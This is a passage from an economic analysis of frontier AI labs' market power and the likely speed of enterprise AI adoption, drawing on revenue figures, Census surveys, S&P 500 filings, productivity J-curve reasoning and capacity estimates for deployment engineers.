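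Some followers may be learning directly from the leaders' products. Between 5% and 7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its rules. Fried reports that some experts attribute much of this to distillation, in which a developer trains one model on a huge number of answers from another. If they are right, perhaps $2 billion of Anthropic's revenue came from customers who were helping to shorten its lead.

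The value of a short lead depends on how fast prices fall. According to *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026), the price of a given level of capability falls about tenfold each year. At that rate, a capability that sells for $1 today will sell for 56 cents in three months and 32 cents in six. Nicolas agrees with critics that this makes individual models commodities that their makers will be unable to profit from, but argues that a lab can still make money if it keeps releasing better ones.

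Both positions can be right, depending on the costs. If a new model earns a lab an extra margin of m per month for a lead of L months, it repays its development cost F only when

mL > F.

A model that costs $3 billion to develop and earns an extra $1 billion a month while it leads needs a three-month lead to break even. If a rival catches up in two months, the lab loses $1 billion on the model. Anthropic's dependence on recent models fits Nicolas's account of a race, and its third-quarter loss illustrates how expensive racing is.

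#### Customers who use several models

Research on actual purchases suggests that neither side is entirely right. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models. New models gained users quickly, and their usage levelled off within weeks. Some took customers from competitors, while others mainly attracted new demand. Many applications used several models at once. Fradkin concluded that the models differed enough for their makers to keep some pricing power.

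*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) added data from Microsoft's cloud. It found that the leading models changed often and that no model was best for every use. Open models cost about 90% less than closed ones of similar measured ability, yet closed models kept many of their customers. In a market for identical goods, that price difference would not last. Buyers may be paying for reliability, security or features that benchmarks miss, or they may not have tried to switch.

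OpenRouter is designed for switching between models, so developers who chose it probably use several labs' models more often than a typical hospital or insurer does. A company that uses one lab's model for programming and another's for customer service may also find it hard to swap them, as with cloud computing.

### Whether embedded engineers tie customers to a lab

A lab's engineers could make it harder for a customer to switch to another lab. They connect the model to the customer's data and controls, write evaluations (tests of whether the system does its job), and adjust instructions and software until one particular model passes. They also learn how the organization works in practice, such as which insurance claims need a second opinion even though no manual requires it. A rival would have to repeat some of this work, while the first lab could reuse what it had learned to improve its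 products.

However, much of the deployment work should remain useful if a customer changes models. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to data and tools, in 2024, and OpenAI and Google adopted it the following year. A connection built to the standard can work with any of the three companies' models. Integrators also spread knowledge between the labs. Accenture, for example, trains staff on Claude and works alongside Google's engineers, so a customer that changes labs may be able to keep the same consultants.

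Evaluations could even make switching easier. A bank that has 2,000 past loan applications with known correct decisions can test a rival's model on them over a weekend, instead of guessing whether it is good enough. If the lab keeps the tests, though, the customer has to build its own before it can compare models fairly.

AI also reduces the cost of rewriting connections, as it may for moving between cloud providers. The insurer described earlier had spent 600 engineer-days on work specific to one vendor, which let the vendor charge up to 20% more than an equally good rival over three years. Suppose programming took 400 of those days, and testing and approval took 200. If AI cut the programming by three-quarters and left the rest unchanged, switching would take 300 days and cost $600,000. The vendor could then charge at most 10% more. Testing and approval would make up two-thirds of the remaining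 work, so further improvements in programming would save less and less.

This reply is weaker for agents that act on their own. Staff can notice when a new model drafts worse letters, but if an agent pays suppliers, a new model may make rare mistakes that a short test would miss, and somebody has to accept responsibility for the change. Franzen notes that Anthropic considers it unclear when an agent's actions legally bind the organization using it. Cautious customers may stay with a model whose faults they know, even if a rival's costs less.

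Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from recent models, so customers must have moved their work from older models within months or added new work very fast. Their systems therefore cannot depend very closely on how one particular model behaves. But upgrading within one lab is easier than leaving it, because the account, the security review and usually the software interface stay the same. The L3Harris case is stronger evidence that customers can leave, because the company replaced a frontier model with an open one and kept its Palantir applications. In that case, the engineers' work tied the customer to Palantir and made it easier to leave the lab.

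Embedded engineers can explain only a small part of the labs' present market power, since most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers Ode has never worked with. Anthropic's total personnel expenses were $3.15 billion in the first half of 2026, or 19% of revenue, and most of its staff are presumably not embedded engineers.

A direct test of lock-in would compare similar companies with and without a lab's engineers after a rival releases a clearly better or cheaper model. If the companies with engineers moved much less of their spending to the rival over the next year, the engineers' work would be the likely reason. The labs have the data for this test but have not published it.

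### Three ways the market could develop

The table pairs each outcome with the pattern of deployment labour it would probably produce and with stronger evidence that should count for more.

| Outcome | Deployment labour to expect | Evidence that would outweigh it |
|---|---|---|
| A few dominant labs | Labs' engineers keep serving large customers but need fewer days for each as they reuse software | Margins after research costs, and whether customers stay when a rival is better or cheaper |
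| Interchangeable models | Integrators and customers' staff do most of the work and build for several models | Prices close to the cost of serving, and frequent switching |
| Dominance by cloud companies | Cloud engineers and subsidized partners build inside customers' cloud accounts | Cloud companies' share of labs' revenue, and the terms on which they supply computing |

#### A few dominant labs

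The labs already have the sales this outcome requires, but not the lasting profits. Scale would help the leaders most if research kept getting more expensive, because fewer companies could afford it.

Automated research could matter even more. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core plan as using AI to improve AI, and Anthropic told investors that its models might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress. If a lab with a three-month lead did research twice as fast as its rivals, after a year its lead would be 15 months at the rivals' pace. If AI sped up the rivals' research equally, the lead would not grow.

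A lead of more than a year over open-weight models, combined with margins like SAP's, would be convincing evidence that the labs are dominant, while a lead that stays at three months would count against dominance. Both conclusions would hold however many engineers the labs deployed, even if they deployed none.

#### Interchangeable models

If models became interchangeable, their price would fall towards the cost of serving them, which for Anthropic is now about 15 cents per dollar of sales. Where many integrators competed for business, users would keep most of the saving. But if the bank in the earlier example paid $500,000 less for its model, an integrator with rare knowledge of bank lending could raise its fee by nearly as much.

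Given SAP's history, integrators doing most of the deployment work would not be enough to confirm that models have become commodities. Anthropic's plan to train 10,000 engineers at other firms could produce the same division of work whether or not its models do.

It is also unclear who would pay for new models at such prices. A lab whose revenue only covered the cost of serving its models could not fund research, so some labs would close or merge, and the survivors might be able to raise prices again. Prices could stay low for longer if governments, or companies that profit from something else, kept paying for open models. Amazon, for example, sells computing and gives away Ergo's weights.

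Price cuts alone would be weak evidence that competition is taking away labs' profits, since costs are falling too. Demirer and colleagues estimated that a 1% price cut raises use by slightly more than 1% in the short run. If a lab cut its prices by 20% and use rose by 25%, revenue would stay the same and serving costs would rise only from 15 to about 19 cents per dollar of revenue. To show that competition was taking away profits, margins after research costs would have to shrink at several labs over several years.

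#### Dominance by cloud companies

Nearly half of Anthropic's first-half revenue came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The same companies invest in Anthropic, rent it computers and sell competing services. They collect both fees on its sales and rent for its computing, and Anthropic owes much of that rent even if the prices it charges collapse. Kedrosky compares Anthropic to companies that depended on Windows while competing with Microsoft.

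Cloud companies can also limit how fast a lab grows. According to Franzen, Anthropic has at times asked for more computing than they were willing to supply. If cloud companies kept the best terms for their own models, a lab with better technology could still lose customers. Their deployment programmes would help them win those customers, because a system that Amazon's engineers build in a customer's AWS account is easiest to run with whatever AWS offers.

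The labs have some protection from their suppliers. Anthropic buys from several that compete with one another, and it is building up dedicated infrastructure, Anthropic Direct, to replace its expensive short-term computing. It has also promised to pay Google's cloud business about $121.3 billion, so Anthropic cannot easily leave Google, and Google would lose a very large customer if Anthropic failed.

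If independent labs made a growing share of their sales through cloud marketplaces, paid higher fees and got worse terms for computing, that would point to dominance by the cloud companies. If Anthropic instead sold more of its models directly and kept its computing costs below half of its revenue, the cloud companies would look more like ordinary suppliers, even with thousands of engineers in customers' offices.

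## What the evidence implies for the speed of enterprise AI adoption

The labs' revenue can grow quickly while most large organizations still work much as they did before AI. Forecasts of adoption should therefore separate access, regular use and redesigned processes. An organization has access once some employees have an AI tool for their work, and regular use once many of them rely on it every week. It has redesigned a process once AI has changed who does the work, the order of the steps and who checks the result. Access takes little deployment labour and redesign takes the most.

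### Access and regular use

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau surveys 200,000 employers from a panel of 1.2 million, so each business answers once every twelve weeks, as Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. In the round that ended on 4 October 2026, 24.6% of businesses had used AI in the previous two weeks, up from 17.3% in November 2025, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Over the six most recent rounds, AI use averaged 40.7% among businesses with at least 250 employees and 23.8% among those with 20 to 49.

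Businesses have adopted AI slightly faster than they expected. In late April, 19.8% were using it and 23.0% expected to be using it within six months. By early October, the share using it had already passed 23.0%.

Older Census figures are much lower because the question was narrower. Until November 2025, the bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, and the share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10%. When the bureau asked about any business function instead, the share jumped to about 18% (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). A chart that joins the two series therefore shows a jump caused by the new wording. Under either wording, a business could answer yes if it had a company-wide system or if one employee had drafted a letter with a chatbot.

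*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI. The Census figure is probably lower partly because it includes employers with only a few staff. More than two-thirds of the executives used AI regularly, but their use averaged only 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week.

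Account records show how much organizations use AI without relying on anyone's memory. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of OpenAI's chatbot that organizations manage centrally. They measured output in tokens, the words and parts of words that the model writes. Total output grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Output for organizations that already had the product in June 2025 grew almost fourfold, which accounted for about half of the total increase.

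Usage accelerated in early 2026 among old and new customers at the same time. If the growth had come only from each organization gradually learning to use the product, customers that started at different times should have accelerated at different times. An improvement in the product or its models is a more likely cause, and it would have required little new deployment labour.

The researchers worked for OpenAI as employees or paid contractors, and their data cover only one of its products. Longer answers increase token counts even if nobody gets more useful work done. Six months after an organization adopted the product, more than half of its active users were writing documents with it in a given week, and nearly half were doing technical computer work. An employee can often do either without changing anyone else's job, so even heavy use may involve little redesign of jobs.

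### Redesigned processes at large companies

Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, searched the annual reports that large American companies file with regulators for signs of deeper changes. They extracted the paragraphs mentioning AI or related terms and had a language model, GPT-5-mini, score each company from 1 to 5. A score of 3 means that AI is part of particular products or processes, a 4 that the company uses AI in production and expects a financial result, and a 5 that AI is central to its strategy and embedded across the business. The table shows the share of companies that scored 5.

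| Companies | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 13.5% | 25.3% | 36.0% | 50.0% |
| Finance | 0.0% | 1.9% | 9.4% | 3.8% |
| All others | 1.0% | 1.9% | 4.5% | 5.7% |
| Whole S&P 500 | 3.1% | 5.4% | 9.0% | 11.4% |

The rise from 1.0% to 5.7% outside technology and finance is the most relevant for ordinary large companies, but the 2025 figure is only about 20 companies. Many more have started but not got that far. In 2025, 45% of the whole group and 85% of its banks scored 3.

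Companies face legal penalties for materially false statements in these reports, which should discourage exaggeration. Industries with high average scores also tended to have high AI use in the Census survey and in data on AI purchases. Still, the scores depend on what a company chooses to write. Netflix has long used machine learning to recommend films, yet it scored 1 every year from 2016 to 2025. Nvidia scored 5 every year, but it sells chips for AI, so its reports would discuss AI at length regardless of how its own staff worked. The fall in finance from 9.4% to 3.8% amounts to about three companies and may reflect changes in their wording more than in their work.

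### Why productivity can fall before it rises

Few businesses have noticed large effects so far. In 95.7% of answers to a Census supplement that ended in February 2026, businesses said AI had not changed their total employment, and the rest were split almost evenly between increases and decreases. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. This could mean that AI is not very useful to most companies, or that they are still paying for changes that will help later.

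Economists call the second possibility the productivity J-curve. Suppose a company has 100 employees and produces services worth $10 million a year. For two years, ten employees stop serving customers and redesign the company's processes around AI. In the third year they return to their old jobs, and the new processes raise output to 6% above its original level.

| Year | Measured output | Unmeasured investment, at cost | Total | Measured output per employee |
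|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the project | $10.0 million | $0 | $10.0 million | $100,000 |
| First | $9.0 million | $1.0 million | $10.0 million | $90,000 |
| Second | $9.0 million | $1.0 million | $10.0 million | $90,000 |
| Third | $10.6 million | $0 | $10.6 million | $106,000 |

The accounts record the ten employees' wages as a cost but do not count the new processes as an asset. Measured productivity therefore falls by 10%, although the staff are producing as much as before, counting the processes they are building. In the third year, measured productivity rises by 18%, which overstates the improvement because the company is now using a $2 million asset missing from its accounts. If that asset has to earn $400,000 a year to cover its wear and the cost of capital, only $200,000 of the $600,000 gain is a true rise in productivity.

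The company needs another three years and four months of higher output to recover the $2 million it gave up. Until the third year, a successful project and a failed one would look the same in its accounts, so a fall in productivity is not evidence that a rise will follow.

Yu and colleagues found a similar curve in profits. Outside technology, a company's profit margin was about 2.7 percentage points lower when it scored 3 than when it scored 1, and 12.6 points higher when it scored 5. The early dip was no longer statistically significant when they compared companies with others in the same sector and year, and the later rise relied on very few companies. Profitable companies may also simply have more money to spend on AI. Revenue per employee was about 4% lower at score 3 and no higher at score 5, so there is no sign yet of a lasting gain in productivity.

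### Computers paid off more over longer periods

The record for earlier computers is longer. *Computing Productivity* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2003) followed 527 large American companies from 1987 to 1994 and related growth in each company's computers to growth in its output over periods of one to seven years. Computers earned a normal return over one year, but their contribution was up to five times greater over five to seven years.

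In one set of estimates from a working version of *Computing Productivity* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2000), which covered about 600 companies, 10% more computer equipment was associated with 0.09% more output over one year and 0.44% more over seven. Computers accounted for about 1% of the value of the companies' output, so with a normal return, 10% more equipment would have raised output by about 0.1%.

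Brynjolfsson and Hitt attributed the difference to the reorganization and other investments that companies made around their computers. Their main data covered hardware but not software or computer staff, so the long-run figure also includes the returns on those. Research and development showed no similar rise over longer periods, which makes it less likely that successful companies were just investing more in everything.

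Errors in the data could explain part of the pattern, because they distort one-year changes more than seven-year changes. With a method designed to correct for this, most of the increase came within three years. The sample also included few banks or insurers, which use computers heavily. The evidence therefore supports a delay of several years but does not establish its exact length. On that timetable, a company that began reorganizing around AI in 2025 might not see most of the benefit until between 2028 and 2032. That would still be much faster than the four decades factory electrification took to affect national productivity.

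### How many projects the engineers could complete

Adoption could also be slow because too few people know how to do the work. Suppose that all 6,000 experts in Microsoft's deployment business work in teams of four and that each project takes 45 working days. A project then needs 180 engineer-days, about as many as one of Amazon's engagements. In a year of 250 working days, the teams could complete

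6,000 × 250 ÷ (4 × 45) ≈ 8,300 projects.

That is about 17 for every company in the S&P 500, or enough for one project each at 70% of the nearly 11,800 listed US companies that Chatterji and colleagues could not match to a ChatGPT Enterprise account. Many of those companies are fairly small, and the median has 424 employees.

However, one project rarely transforms a large company. If each S&P 500 company had 100 processes worth redesigning and each process took one project, there would be 50,000 projects. The table shows how long they would take under different assumptions, changed one at a time.

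| Change from the basic case | Projects in the first year | Years to complete 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8,300 | 6.0 |
| Teams of six | 5,600 | 9.0 |
| Teams of two | 16,700 | 3.0 |
| Staff spend only 60% of their time on projects | 5,000 | 10.0 |
| Half the projects reuse earlier work and need a third of the labour | 12,500 | 4.0 |
| Labour per project falls by 20% a year | 8,300 | 4.1 |
| Labour per project falls by 50% a year | 8,300 | 2.8 |

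The size of a project matters even more than these changes. A typical ERP installation in the 1990s needed perhaps 3,000 days of work by outsiders. If redesigning a company around AI took as much outside work, the same 6,000 people could complete only 500 projects a year, or one for each company in the S&P 500.

The supply of engineers can also grow. If the 10,000 people Anthropic plans to train by the end of 2027 all worked full-time on 180-day projects, they and Microsoft's staff could complete about 22,000 projects a year. Integrators could add many more.

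Customers may limit adoption more than the supply of engineers does. If each S&P 500 company can manage only ten redesigns a year, together they can take on 5,000 projects a year, fewer than Microsoft's staff could supply. Redesigning 100 processes would then take each company ten years, however many engineers were available. The speed of adoption therefore depends on whether AI can reduce the customers' work as well as the engineers'.

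### How much of its own deployment AI can do

The main reason to expect AI to spread faster than earlier technologies is that it can do some of the work of installing it. An AI agent can read a payroll system's documentation, write the code to connect to it and test the result, whereas an electric motor could not help rebuild the factory that used it. Each improvement in the models could therefore make the next installation cheaper.

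In 2025 the accounting and consulting firm KPMG connected an AI assistant sold by SAP to its own records of past software migrations. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving about 90 minutes a day, according to *From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026). In an eight-hour day, that is 19% of their time. If consultants spent all of it on other projects, the same staff could complete 23% more projects, which would raise the capacity model's total from 8,300 to about 10,300.

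The time saved at KPMG is the consultants' own estimate, and it comes from only one firm. The assistant also depended on 200,000 pages of internal documentation and a large collection of other project material. People had to decide which of three million documents were worth giving it. A competitor can buy the same assistant but not KPMG's archive, so a company whose staff never wrote down what they did may not save as much time.

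The agent that Ode built for LogicGate is also encouraging, because it helped cut the time to set up a customer by at least a quarter. But neither case shows that AI can carry out a whole redesign without people. The table separates the parts of the job that AI could speed up from those that may still take time.

| Task | What AI could do | What could still cause delay |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting systems | Read documentation, write code and fix errors | Each system's owner has to grant access |
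| Learning how people work | Search records and interview employees | Staff may forget exceptions or hide shortcuts |
| Testing | Run thousands of past cases | Managers have to decide which mistakes are acceptable |
| Training | Answer questions and create exercises | Employees need time to practise |
| Redesigning jobs | Propose and compare new processes | Departments have to agree on who does what |
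| Assigning responsibility | Keep records and flag risky decisions | A person or organization has to accept liability |

A company could avoid some of these delays by giving agents work within its existing processes. An agent that can use the same screens and documents as an employee may need few custom integrations. The company would delay most of the benefits of redesign, as factories did when they attached electric motors to old line shafts, but many companies might find cheaper work within an old process valuable enough.

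### Permissions, undocumented knowledge and management

Granting permissions to an AI agent can take time for good reason. An agent that pays suppliers may need to read contracts, change bank details and send money. Companies usually divide these powers among several employees to prevent fraud. Before one agent can do the whole job, somebody has to either decide whether it may hold all three powers or design new checks around it. AI can draft the rules, but the company still bears the loss if they fail.

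Undocumented knowledge is harder to separate from the work. Castellacci draws on Greenstein and Bresnahan's finding that co-invention depends on knowledge of the user's processes and data, which purchased tools could not easily replace. That finding comes from the early 1990s, when no tool could read a company's emails or question its staff. An AI system could interview 200 claims handlers in an afternoon and compare their answers, so this obstacle may now be smaller. But people often struggle to explain how they make a judgement, and employees who expect to lose their jobs have little reason to help.

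Past investment also seems to affect how quickly companies adopt AI. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (Schubert, 2026) used US job postings to test whether companies that had adopted remote work were quicker to adopt generative AI. To isolate cause, it used differences in how strongly local competition for workers had pushed companies to offer remote jobs. A 10 percentage point increase in the remote share of a company's postings in 2021 and 2022 raised the share mentioning generative AI over the next two years by 0.4 percentage points.

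Schubert argues that remote work led companies to build digital systems and hire technical and managerial staff who later helped them adopt AI. The evidence is indirect because it comes from job postings, which show what skills a company wants, not how much AI its employees use. It still suggests that two companies with the same AI model may adopt it at different speeds because of decisions they made years earlier. Chatterji and colleagues likewise found that companies that had spent more per employee on selling and administration, a rough measure of organizational investment, were more likely to buy ChatGPT Enterprise. That link was weaker and no longer statistically significant when they excluded technology and research-intensive industries.

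Management attention may be the hardest part to automate. Yu and colleagues cite research by Christos Makridis, which found that employees were more likely to use AI often if they understood their organization's plan for it. AI can help managers write such a plan, but they also have to settle conflicts between departments and convince staff that the plan is serious. Caution can also be sensible, because a mistake by an agent that orders parts can disrupt suppliers and customers as well as the company using it.

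Adoption is therefore most likely to be fast in programming, testing and document search, and slower where somebody has to grant authority, accept blame or change another person's job. Companies that already have good records and clear responsibilities should be able to adopt AI much faster than average.

### Forecasts and how to test them

The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to have modest effects over three years. On average, they forecast that it will raise productivity at their companies by 1.4% (less than half a percentage point a year), raise output by 0.8%, and cut employment by 0.7%. Employees expect it to increase employment by 0.5%. Executives know their own organizations, but they may underestimate how quickly the technology will improve, as businesses did in April when they predicted their AI use six months ahead.

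Forecasts of fast adoption that are as specific about ordinary companies are hard to find. Anthropic's spending commitments of about $895 billion imply that it expects rapid growth. If the company had to pay them evenly over ten years and computing took half of its revenue, it would need about $179 billion of revenue a year, 2.6 times its annual rate in the third quarter of 2026. But coding tools and consumers could provide much of that growth, so Anthropic could be right about its revenue even if banks and hospitals adopted AI slowly.

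The S&P 500 scores allow a more direct, though rough, projection. When adoption follows an S-shaped curve, the ratio of companies that have adopted the technology to those that haven't grows by the same percentage each year. Outside technology and finance, this ratio grew by about 82% a year between 2022 and 2025, but by only 28% in the last of those years. The table shows the projected share of companies with a score of 5 at each of these rates, and also if the share keeps rising by its average of 1.6 percentage points a year.

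| Assumption | 2026 | 2027 | Year the share reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve at the average rate for 2022–25 | 10% | 17% | about 2030 |
| S-curve at the 2024–25 rate | 7% | 9% | about 2036 |
| Steady rise of 1.6 points a year | 7% | 9% | about 2053 |

The same four years of data are thus consistent with estimates more than two decades apart. Most companies will file their reports for 2026 in early 2027, but the difference between 7% and 10% is only about ten companies, so one unusual year could mislead. The reports for 2027 should be more informative, but even they will not distinguish between the two slower projections, which differ little until the 2030s.

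Records of individual projects could indicate sooner whether adoption will be fast. Fast adoption would be more likely if the engineer-days needed for comparable projects halved each year, and if companies without outside engineers put AI into production about as quickly as those with them. It would also be more likely if usage kept jumping at both old and new customers whenever better models arrived.

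Slow adoption would be more likely if AI cut programming time but companies still took as many months to get from purchase to live use, since the delay would then lie in approvals and decisions. It would also be more likely if a large share of companies were still at score 3 several years from now, or if AI bills were rising at companies whose output per employee had not improved five to seven years after they began to reorganize.
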